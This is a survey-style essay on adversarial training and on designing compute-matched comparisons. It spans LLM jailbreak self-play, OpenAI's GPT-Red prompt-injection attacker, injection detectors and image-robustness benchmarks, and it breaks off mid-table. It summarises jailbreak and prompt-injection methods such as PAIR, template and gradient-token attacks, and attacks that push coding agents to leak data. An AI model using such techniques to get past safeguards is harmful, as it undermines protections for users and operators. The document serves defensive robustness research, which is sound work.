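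The result could depend on the choice of frozen attacker. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a defender that never changed, and it ended up using a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30 per cent. Prompts from the narrow attacker would make a weak control, much as frozen copies from one linear model did in the census experiment. Attacks saved throughout a self-play run would make a stronger control, because they keep the variety and rising difficulty of self-play but cannot respond to the new defender.

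The tests with live attackers have the same gap. Liu and colleagues ran three automated jailbreak-search methods against the finished model, and the success rate of one, PAIR, on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent after self-play. They compared self-play only with the original models in these tests, so it is unknown how the defender-only arm would have done. Adaptation in training should matter most here, because the test attacker adapts too.

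It is also unclear how best to use the budget. On Qwen2.5-14B, a self-play version without private reasoning or supervised training had a WildJailbreak rate of 30.8 per cent and a win rate of 37.7 on general instructions. It was more robust than the version with supervised training and almost as good at conversation, though it answered slightly fewer harmless prompts (94.8 per cent against 96.9). On Llama the same shortcut failed badly, and the model answered only 52.8 per cent of harmless prompts.

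### A frozen attacker that gave a lower attack rate

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) include a frozen attacker in *MAGIC*. They use separate models for the attacker and defender, arguing that opposite goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions. The attacker first learns from examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request. Training then alternates between updating the defender and updating the attacker, keeping the other model fixed each time.

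For Qwen2.5-7B, they compared the full method with simpler versions. The no-attacker version trains on plain harmful requests. The frozen version keeps the attacker fixed after its initial training and updates only the defender. All figures are percentages, and the two middle columns give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Plain harmless prompts | Win rate on general instructions |
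|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Adaptive attacker | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The model trained without an attacker refused half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, so it had apparently learned to refuse anything odd. Adding a frozen attacker raised the answer rate on these prompts by 42 points without changing attack success. Making the attacker adaptive raised the answer rate by another 5.2 points, while attack success rose by 7.1 points, so adaptation would look harmful if attack success were the only measure.

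The adaptive version was much better on plain harmless prompts and general instructions. Wen and colleagues conclude that it strikes the best balance, which is a reasonable reading of the table, but the table doesn't show that adaptation makes a model more robust. Each version is one point on a trade-off between resisting attacks and being useful, and the frozen version might reach the adaptive version's point with a larger penalty for refusing harmless requests, or with less training. Running each version at several settings would show whether one resists attacks better than the other at the same level of usefulness.

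The adaptive version probably used more compute. If both versions made the same number of defender updates, the frozen one used much less, because it skipped the attacker's updates and the many trial prompts each update requires. The table also gives one figure per version and no spread across runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Wen and colleagues report lower attack rates than Self-RedTeam, but the comparison mixes many changes. Unlike Self-RedTeam's attacker, theirs had initial training, partly on reasoning written by a large commercial model. They also used a different judge, and for Llama they copied the Self-RedTeam figures from the original paper. Such details make a large difference even before any training, when Qwen2.5-7B had a WildJailbreak attack rate of 86.4 per cent in Liu and colleagues' tests and 70.1 per cent in Wen and colleagues'.

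### Frozen, querying and trained attackers at OpenAI

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment of this kind. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to find prompt injections, using about as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. The model can send a trial attack to a defender, read the result and revise the attack before submitting a final version.

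The researchers first tested how much this ability to revise helps a frozen attacker on tasks in which it tries to make the defender break a higher-priority instruction. The attacker made either $N$ independent attempts or $N$ sequential attempts, learning from each. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead was larger at high numbers of queries. This comparison of search methods is well matched, like the one between the worst of $k$ random copies and $k$ steps of PGD. It measures the strength of an attack, not the robustness of a model trained on it.

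For the second question, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series defender against three kinds of attacker:

- a frozen language model that writes attacks from instructions alone
- the same kind of frozen model, with permission to query the defender and revise
- an attacker that reinforcement learning updates along with the defender.

They then used tests held out from training to measure resistance to direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

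Only the first of these attackers is fully frozen. The second has fixed weights, but its attacks still respond to the defender's current state, as PGD's do. Comparing the first attacker with the second therefore measures the effect of adaptation within each attack, and comparing the second with the third measures what the attacker gains by learning from one attack to the next. Few experiments in any field separate these two effects.

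The account of the experiment doesn't give the compute used in each of the three arms, the number of attacks each defender saw or the number of queries. The results follow each defender over the course of training, so they may compare the arms at equal amounts of defender training. That comparison would leave out the compute used for updating the third attacker and for the second attacker's queries. An attacker with frozen weights could use the same compute to make more queries per attack, and the sequential-search experiment suggests that this would make its attacks stronger. The ranking is good evidence that a learning attacker helps, but it can't show how much of the gain would remain if the arms used equal compute.

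### Which attacker trained GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6, one of its 2026 production models, more robust. According to a shorter OpenAI announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red finished training against models up to GPT-5.5 before it generated attacks for training GPT-5.6. Its weights were therefore apparently fixed while GPT-5.6 learned. Similarly, in the experiments with learned image alterations, training a new network on policies replayed from an earlier run kept most of the benefit.

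The researchers sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on whole datasets and one field, agentic coding, that they had held back from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89 per cent in the best case. On one class of difficult direct injections, it resisted 95.9 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1, whose training had included no attacks from GPT-Red's family of models. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as many cases in the company's hardest direct-injection test as its best production model from four months earlier.

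These comparisons cannot isolate the attacker's contribution, because successive GPT models differ in much more than their attack data. Models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. A controlled test would train GPT-5.6 twice from the same starting point, once with GPT-Red's attacks and once with the same number of attacks from an ordinary model, such as GPT-5.5, using the same tools.

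Some evidence shows how those two sets of attacks would differ. On ten tasks in which the attacker tries to make a coding agent leak data, the researchers compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 by the number of tokens each had generated, with three runs each. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. So GPT-Red's training produced attacks that GPT-5.5 did not find with the same amount of generation. That training took an enormous amount of compute, so the compute per useful attack depends on how many later models it is spread across, as with AutoAugment's policy search.

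Training against a fixed defender again narrowed the attacker's range. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that such attackers did well against the defender they had trained on and worse against others. Self-play with a single defender also tended to settle on a few tactics, and adding many different defenders reduced the problem. A control should therefore also match the variety of defenders, since a frozen attacker previously trained against nine defenders might improve a model more than an adaptive attacker trained against only one.

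### Paraphrases against an adaptive attack

In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (August 2026), Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik compared an adaptive adversary with plain augmentation on a smaller problem. They trained a detector that removes suspicious sentences from a text before an AI agent reads it. A fixed language model turns each sentence and its context into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small network classifies the embedding as malicious or harmless.

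The first kind of adversarial training alters the embedding directly, using the one-step attack from fast adversarial training on images against the current detector. The altered embedding may not correspond to any possible sentence. The second kind uses a language model to paraphrase the malicious sentences without reference to the detector, so it is augmentation, even though the researchers call it adversarial training.

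Both kinds use the same objective, in which $\alpha$ sets the weight on altered examples:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{altered}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{original}}.$$

Varying $\alpha$ from zero upwards traces a curve of attack success against the agent's success at its ordinary tasks. The MAGIC experiment lacks this kind of comparison. Varying $\alpha$ also gives both methods the same range of weights on altered data.

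In the final test, an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote its injections against the complete, defended agent. With GPT-4o mini as the agent and no defence, these attacks succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time on a standard set of tasks. The detector without adversarial training cut this to 8.0 per cent. Both kinds of adversarial training could lower it to zero with a modest drop in completed tasks. Their trade-off curves were nearly the same, though paraphrasing typically preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness.

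In this experiment, augmentation that did not use the detector worked at least as well as an attack updated as the detector changed, even against an adaptive test attacker. The adaptive method also used less compute, because its extra gradient step passes only through a small network, while every paraphrase requires a language model to generate text. However, paraphrases can be stored and reused, so the compute needed to generate them does not grow with the number of training passes.

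Adaptation may still help with text despite this result. The adaptive attack could produce embeddings that no sentence has, so some of the training may have prepared the detector for impossible inputs. Paraphrasing produced realistic inputs, and that advantage may have cancelled out the benefit of adaptation. An attacker that writes real paraphrases and revises them after seeing the detector's output would separate the effects of adaptation and realism. So would a control that adds random noise to the embeddings, of the same size as the gradient step. Theory predicts that the noise would have much less effect than the gradient step.

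Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik included a control that requires no extra training. A detector can block more attacks by removing sentences at a lower level of suspicion, so they also tested the original detector at a range of thresholds. The value of adversarial training varied greatly by type of task. For banking and workplace chat, it lowered attack success considerably with little or no loss of usefulness. For tasks on GitHub, a site for sharing code, it lowered attack success only modestly, with a significant loss of usefulness, and the researchers recommend using almost none of it there.

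## Leaderboards and cost curves

Compute-matched experiments are scarce, but scores are publicly available for dozens of robust image classifiers tested against the same attack. The highest score does not necessarily identify the best training method.

The best-known ranking is RobustBench, which tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Its CIFAR-10 list for the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255 has 99 entries, ranging from 73.71 per cent robust accuracy to zero for an ordinary network. A common test is valuable because defences often look stronger than they are, though AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One 2021 entry scored 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack but 64.20 per cent once the testers added attacks computed on a related network. RobustBench standardises only the test, and entrants can train however they like.

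Two 2021 papers, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, show how much this freedom matters. Both added synthetic images to the training data, and both have leaderboard entries for the same three networks.

| Network | 1 million synthetic images (%) | 100 million synthetic images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (small) | 56.66 | 58.50 |
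| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (large) | 64.20 | 66.10 |

The largest network scores about 7.5 points higher than the smallest in either column, and the extra images come with another 1.8 to 2.7 points. Entries from a single paper can therefore rank as far apart as 17th and 53rd with the same number of synthetic images.

The training adversary has hardly changed. Mądry and colleagues' original PGD training scores 44.04 per cent on the leaderboard. The top entry, from 2024, used a close relative of the same attack, with ten steps instead of seven. Most of the 30-point gap probably comes from larger networks, more data, longer training and better settings.

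### Twenty methods under one protocol

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) argue that RobustBench cannot show which training algorithms are better, because the network, training length, learning-rate schedule, augmentation and synthetic data all vary together. They also worry that with hundreds of millions of synthetic images, some may closely resemble the test images and inflate the scores.

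To remedy this, they reimplemented about 20 methods in one codebase, most of them alternatives to PGD that need less compute. They used each method to train the same network for 100 epochs, with the same schedule and no outside data, and ran each three times. They chose the final model by its robustness on held-out images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for some of the methods. LIET is Pan and Yao's own earlier method.

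| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |
| One step from a random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 | 26.20 | 18.74 | 30 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 49 |

Averaging the weights during training adds 6.16 points to PGD on CIFAR-10 and increases training time by about 1 per cent. That gain is larger than most new algorithms provide.

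Comparing against averaged PGD also changes the benchmark's main result. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 lower-compute methods score above unaveraged PGD (one by 0.01 points), but none scores above averaged PGD. The averaged version is the fairer baseline because Pan and Yao describe averaging as part of the common protocol, so the lower-compute methods presumably used it too. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET leads averaged PGD by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between runs.

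The protocol trains every method for the same number of epochs, but averaged PGD took 2.7 times as long as LIET, so the table does not compare them at equal compute. Someone with 117 minutes for training might do better with LIET and a larger network.

Identical settings can also favour some methods over others. NuAT was the best of the methods that use less compute on CIFAR-10, but the worst of all the methods on the other two datasets, where its results also varied a lot between runs. It may have needed different settings there, a problem that Teymourian and colleagues found with many fast methods.

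### Stopping in time

An older case shows how a series of apparent advances can come from one overlooked setting, the length of training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tracked robust test accuracy throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it peaked at 56.8 per cent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6 per cent while the training loss kept improving. On ImageNet, further training of a published robust model lowered its robust accuracy from 37.3 to 14.5 per cent. Ordinary training rarely shows such a drop, so researchers were used to training for as long as they could.

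At the time, TRADES was among the best methods. It trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for the largest change in the model's output $f$ that an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The TRADES paper reported 56.6 per cent robust accuracy, a clear improvement on the published figures for PGD. But the TRADES result came from a checkpoint saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4 per cent. They then stopped ordinary PGD training at its best point and reached 57.7 per cent with the same network and test attack. Under their own slightly stronger attack, PGD scored 56.8 per cent and TRADES 55.0 per cent.

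Both methods benefited, though probably only slightly, from having their checkpoints picked on the test images. In another run, picking the checkpoint on 1,000 held-out training images instead lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

The RobustBench scores are also close, at 53.42 per cent for the early-stopping paper and 53.08 for TRADES, but they are much weaker evidence of a tie than the direct comparison because the two models are not matched. The early-stopping network is twice as wide, and the TRADES model was trained with a slightly smaller attack limit.

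If an experimenter trains PGD for extra epochs to match the compute of a more compute-intensive method, and then tests only the last checkpoint, PGD may overfit and score lower than it would have with less training. The other method would then win partly because of that overfitting. Each arm should be free to stop early, even if that leaves some of its compute budget unused.

There is a similar result for long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the examples. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) examined the components of the RoBal method and found that one of them, a loss that corrects for class frequency, did about as well alone as the full method and needed much less training time.

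### Augmentation inside adversarial training

Researchers disagree about whether random augmentation helps a model that already trains against an adversary. Rice and colleagues tuned both cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 51.2 per cent with cutout and 50.9 with mixup, while early stopping alone gave 53.1. At the best checkpoint of each run, the figures were 53.3 with cutout, 53.7 with mixup and 53.3 with neither.

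How much augmentation appears to help therefore depends on when in training one measures robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell by 2.1 points from its peak with cutout and by 2.8 with mixup, compared with 8.2 in the main CIFAR-10 run, which used neither. Augmentation seems to have slowed the overfitting without raising the peak much. It would look like a real advance over a baseline that trained too long, but it adds almost nothing to one that stopped in time. The lack of benefit from augmentation in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* is consistent with this.

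Weight averaging plausibly explains the gains in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. If augmentation keeps later checkpoints robust, averaging over them gives a better model, even when the best single checkpoint doesn't improve. Because averaging alone can add several points, an experiment to test this needs four arms: augmentation and weight averaging together, each alone, and neither.

Normalisation may also matter. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) uses separate normalisation layers for lightly and heavily altered images, much as AdvProp does for clean and attacked images. RobustBench lists it at 57.81 per cent, against 53.08 for TRADES on the same network, but their training recipes also differ in other ways. The long-tailed study also found that augmentation raised robustness itself, apparently because rare classes benefited from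 more varied examples.

When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 new images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the robust accuracy of their best checkpoint rose to 59.8 per cent. Their other additions, including altered copies of existing images, all gave much lower accuracy.

### Comparing whole curves

A method that is better at one compute budget may be worse at another, so a comparison at a single budget can mislead. A cost curve plots the best robust accuracy $R_m(C)$ that method $m$ reaches with compute $C$, over a range of budgets. The vertical gap between two curves is the gain in robust accuracy at equal compute, and the horizontal gap is the compute saved at equal robust accuracy. Changes along a single curve show only the effect of more compute.

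The methods in the FastAT Benchmark give a rough idea of such a curve. On CIFAR-10, going from 48.64 to 50.10 per cent multiplies the time by 1.6, and gaining the last 0.39 points, to reach the level of averaged PGD, multiplies it by a further 2.4.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used curves to plan the training runs that now top the CIFAR-10 ranking. They trained eight sizes of network on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

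$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The fitted exponents were $\alpha=0.24$ and $\beta=0.23$.

Compute is proportional to $ND$, so a larger network means fewer images for a given compute budget. With exponents this close, it is best to increase network size and the number of images at about the same rate. Both reducible terms then shrink as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so ten times the compute removes only about 24 per cent of the reducible loss.

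According to the fit, the previous record holder had too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20 per cent fewer operations and trained two more models that beat it.

| Model | Training compute | Parameters | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1 × | 267 million | 70.69 |
| Planned for the same budget | 1 × | 79 million | 71.59 |
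| Planned for a larger budget | about 7 × | 366 million | 73.71 |

The 20 per cent saving in compute and the 0.9-point gain are horizontal and vertical gaps between the curves, respectively, so both are evidence of a more efficient recipe. The three-point gain should not count as an improvement in method, because it mixes better planning with much more compute. None of these results is evidence about the effect of the adversary, because every run used the same ten-step attack with the TRADES loss.

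Even the equal-compute comparison matches only the operations in the training loop, which exclude generating the synthetic images. RobustBench lists 300 million of these images for the smaller network and 50 million for the previous record. The whole project took more than $10^{22}$ operations, about 50 times the compute used for the previous record, so the 20 per cent saving reduces total compute only if many later runs use the formula.

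The formula passed a demanding test. Bartoldson and colleagues had fitted it without small networks trained on large, high-quality datasets, because those runs did worse than it predicted. The 79-million-parameter network is also a small network trained on such a dataset, yet it beat the record.

### Diminishing returns

An earlier study had bleaker results. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, varying the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps, weight averaging and the use of a million synthetic images. They split the range of compute into 19 bins and fitted a power law to the best model in each. In this fit, robust accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01.

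With that exponent, ten times the compute would raise 60 per cent to about 61.4, and reaching 66 per cent would take about 14,000 times the compute. But the exponent is rounded and could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so the multiple needed to reach 66 per cent could be anywhere between about 600 and about 200 million.

The later record used roughly 30 times the compute of the largest runs by Debenedetti and colleagues. Their curve would predict about 62 per cent at that compute, but the record was 73.71 per cent, which shows how fragile such a projection is. The curve described one set of recipes with at most a million synthetic images, while the record used 300 million. Their own implementation also scored only 59.92 per cent with settings meant to copy a published model that had scored 63.58. This gap of 3.66 points is unexplained, and it is larger than most of the differences that people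 use rankings to settle.

The newer curves still flatten. The formula levels off at about 84 per cent robust accuracy with the best synthetic images available to Bartoldson and colleagues, and at about 90 per cent with perfect ones. They estimate that getting close to 90 per cent would take around $10^{30}$ operations. Part of this ceiling comes from the test, because some attacked images no longer clearly show the original object. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model, and the team judged 727 to be unclear in this way. Excluding those images raises the model's score to 79.49 per cent.

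### Curves for language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) drew similar curves for text in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adversarially training classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given robustness but more compute in total, so whether they are easier to make robust depends on whether one counts examples or compute. At every size, attackers gained if both sides doubled their compute, although their advantage shrank as models grew.

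Canale (2026) reanalysed these data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, following a preregistered plan. The compute needed to bring attack success below 10 per cent grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large would need about four times as much adversarial training compute. However, the training recipe also varied with model size, and the exponent may partly reflect that.

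Training curves also leave out the compute a model uses at inference. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra inference compute made vision-language models more robust to strong attacks, provided that training had prepared them to use it. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore need different amounts to produce each robust answer.

### Why the curves remain confounded

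Other things change along with compute on a published curve. In Bartoldson and colleagues' runs, nearly every training image was new, so more compute also meant more data. This probably helps explain why their curves keep rising, whereas Rice and colleagues, who reused the same images, saw robustness fall with longer training.

Taking the best run in each bin adds another bias, because a bin with 30 runs is more likely to contain a lucky one than a bin with three. Debenedetti and colleagues had no repeated runs from which to estimate the size of this effect. A method that its inventors have tuned for years will also have a higher curve than one tried only once.

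All the image curves describe adversarial training alone, which is their main limitation for judging adversaries. They show how robustness grows with compute when an adversary is present, but without a second curve for training on randomly augmented copies, they can't show how much of that robustness comes from the adversary.

Howe and colleagues come closest to supplying one. They trained some classifiers against a weak attack that adds random tokens to the text and redraws them until the classifier makes a mistake or the attempts run out, which resembles worst-of-k training. They then tested these classifiers with a much stronger attack that uses gradients to choose the tokens. For small models, training on the random attack cut the strong attack's success rate from above 95 per cent to below 75, and larger models benefited less. Training on the strong attack itself brought the rate below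 5 per cent for models of all sizes. Theory would predict a wide gap, given how many token sequences are possible. But an attempt with random tokens needs only a forward pass, so the same compute would have allowed many more random attempts or many more training examples.

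## How to design a fair comparison

The published compute curves for image models have no equivalent for random copies, so anyone who wants to know how much an adversary adds will probably have to run the experiment. The researcher has to decide on the claim, the quantity to match, the arms, the compute each arm uses, the tuning, the stopping rules, the tests, the number of runs and the rule for reading the result. It is safest to make these decisions in writing and in that order, before the first full run, because almost any of them can bias the comparison.

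In an invented example, a researcher wants a CIFAR-10 classifier that copes with shadows. Each shadow is a 4 × 4 grid of brightness changes, blended smoothly across the image, so it has 16 dimensions. The adversary is ten-step PGD on those 16 values. To first order, the best of 21 random directions achieves about 47 per cent of the adversary's effect in 16 dimensions, compared with nearly all of it in three and almost none in 3,072, so theory doesn't settle this case in advance.

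### The claim and the quantity to match

To test whether adversarial training improves robustness to shadows, the researcher must specify what it is being compared with. The researcher could make the causal claim that training on shadows PGD finds against the current model gives higher accuracy under attack than spending the same compute on random shadows, or the practical claim that PGD training is the best known use of that compute. Testing the causal claim requires equal passes, weight updates and tuning, while testing the practical claim requires only equal total compute.

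Which method performs best can depend on the unit used to measure the compute budget. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that the ranking of its methods changes depending on whether the budget counts updates, candidate evaluations or elapsed time. In one comparison with the same number of candidate evaluations, a rival method makes 100 times as many updates as the new one. Each table in the paper states its unit, which is worth copying.

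The baselines also have to fit the claim. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a new safety method that causes fewer safety violations than an ordinary learning algorithm. That result is expected, and a stronger comparison would include other safety methods. For the practical claim about shadows, the researcher therefore adds a strong baseline that uses random copies with a consistency penalty and no adversary.

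### The arms and the cost sheet

In the compute tally for the shadow experiment, one unit is a forward pass for one image. Every run lasts 100 epochs, and the figures are per training image.

| Arm | Units per update | Copies learned from | Training units | Share of one-off costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Random-copies, eight per image | 24 | 800 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Worst of 21 | 23 | 100 | 2,300 | 0 |
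| Frozen-adversary | 23 | 100 | 2,300 | 113 |
| Adaptive | 23 | 100 | 2,300 | 0 |
| Random copies with penalty | 24 | 800 | 2,400 | 0 |

The frozen adversary runs the same ten-step search as the adaptive one, but against three fixed, trained networks. Using three is safer than using one because the census experiment suggests that copies made against a single network can reveal the label. Training the three networks takes 900 units of compute, shared across the arm's eight final runs. Apart from the plain arm, all the arms use amounts of compute within 5 per cent of one another.

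A compute summary should also give the adversary's step size and number of steps, so that readers can check how strong the training attack was. In the census experiment, Rivas and Frank limited training perturbations to 0.3, but ten steps of 0.01 starting from the original record can move an input by at most 0.10.

The sheet should list measured hours as well as planned ones. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison in which three automated machine-learning systems received the same "budget" setting. Two treated it as a hard time limit, while the third checked it only between rounds of a loop and could run over. Reporting the time each system took would have exposed the problem.

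### Equal tuning

Small differences in settings can outweigh the effect under study. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings in more than 20 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10. The papers used 30 to 300 epochs, batches of 32 to 256 images, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. In the paper's own experiments, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, which is more than the gain reported for most new methods.

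Giving every arm identical settings doesn't solve this, because the best settings differ between methods. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested this on optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for one optimizer and 0.1 for a closely related one. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. But tuning the learning rate alone made a common version of the standard baseline up to twice as fast. Against a fully tuned baseline, the best new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast for small models and only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

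The arms need a comparable opportunity to perform well, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts it. The simplest way is to give each arm the same number of random trials over settings and ranges published in advance. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) does this for optimizers at four levels of tuning, starting with a single run, so readers can see which methods need a lot of tuning.

Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, recommend reporting the result a user should expect after any given number of trials. A calculation from earlier work by Dodge and colleagues gives this without any further training. Sort the held-out scores from $n$ random trials from worst to best, as $v_1\le\dots\le v_n$. The expected best score after $k$ trials is

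$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\left[\Big(\frac{i}{n}\Big)^k-\Big(\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^k\right].$$

With 20 trials and $k=5$, the top score gets a weight of 23 per cent and the next one 18 per cent. A method that does well at only one rare setting will score poorly for small $k$, even if its best result is excellent. A badly chosen search range wastes most of the trials, so Prabhu Teja S and colleagues count the ranges as part of the method.

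In the shadow experiment, each arm gets 20 full-length trials over the learning rate, the weight decay and the strength of the training shadows. The adaptive arm's trials take 46,000 units per image, two and a half times as much as its eight final runs. The plain arm's trials take only 6,000, so it could run 153 trials on the adaptive arm's tuning budget. An equal number of trials is enough for the causal claim, but for the practical claim, the method that needs less compute should be allowed to use the extra trials.

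Tuning an augmentation method can take far more compute than running an untuned one and still not give higher accuracy. Müller and Hutter tuned a rival augmentation method on CIFAR-10 by trying all 90 combinations of its two settings, which took 91 full training runs including the final one. The tuned method reached 96.42 per cent accuracy, while their own untuned random method reached 96.62 per cent with one run.

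### Stopping rules

The checkpoint used for each arm is the one with the highest accuracy on 5,000 images held out from the training set, under the same attack for every arm. This way, a large training budget doesn't lower the score of an arm whose robustness peaks early. Choosing the checkpoint on the test images would inflate the scores, possibly more for an arm whose accuracy swings widely during training.

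Each training budget also needs its own run, with a learning-rate schedule that fits its length. Training each arm once and comparing the arms partway through can mislead, because Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the order of two optimizers can flip, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows this rule to test whether its baselines were slow only because their recipes were written for long runs. Each baseline got a separate run for every training length, with a matching schedule and a choice of five learning rates. The new method still led the best baseline by 0.7 to 1.0 points, which is much more convincing than a lead over the published recipes.

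### Tests that don't favour one arm

If the final test uses the training adversary, the adaptive arm has an advantage because only it has trained against that adversary. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how misleading such a test can be. They trained networks on ImageNet-100 against PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel, then tested them with that attack and six others, including warping, fog and snow. A network scores 100 on an attack if it resists it as well as a network trained against that attack. Raising the training limit from 4 to 16 raised the score on the training attack from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average score on the six unseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5.

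The size of the test attack also matters. One of the tested networks seemed to resist warping when the distortions were small but failed when they were larger, so each reported score averages the results at six distortion sizes.

A weak test attack can also make one arm look better than it is. Pang and colleagues tried a version of adversarial training that stops the attack early on some images. It improved accuracy on clean images, and its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was less than a point below the standard version's, which seemed an acceptable trade-off. Under the stronger AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 1.9 to 2.6 points lower than the standard version's.

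Attacks made for one model may be weak against another, so each trained network needs its own fresh attacks, generated with the same compute. *AttackBench* (2024) gives the attacks it compares the same compute limit by capping the number of forward and backward passes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of that project, reports on 102 attacks against nine networks. The quality of the code made a large difference. One well-known attack reached 90.9 per cent of the best known result on CIFAR-10 in one software library and only 26 per cent in another. The project also keeps the best altered image that an attack finds within the compute limit, whereas many libraries return the last one.

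For the shadow experiment, the researcher attacks each trained network with PGD from several random starts and with a large random search, and counts an image as correct only if neither attack makes the network misclassify it. The random search is included because PGD can get stuck, as gradient attacks do with rotations. The researcher also tests the networks on rotations and blur, which no arm has trained on.

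### Risk-compute curves

Equal attacker compute is harder to arrange for language models, because one attempt by one kind of attacker can cost many times as much as an attempt by another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose plotting attack success against the compute the attacker has used. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of harmful requests that succeed within $\lambda$ attempts, and $C(\lambda)$ the average number of operations per request up to that point, counting nothing after a success. The risk-compute curve plots $R$ against $C$ as $\lambda$ grows. A simple summary is the compute at which the attacker first reaches 50 per cent success:

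$$C_{50}=\min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda): R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\,\}.$$

The experiment compared three attacks. A template attack inserts the request into one of eight prewritten prompts that disguise it. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request after each refusal. The gradient attack adds a string of tokens to the request and improves it by testing 128 variants at every step. The table gives $C_{50}$ in trillions of operations, followed by the success rate after ten attempts. SafeRL is a version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extra safety training.

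| Model | Gradient attack | PAIR | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
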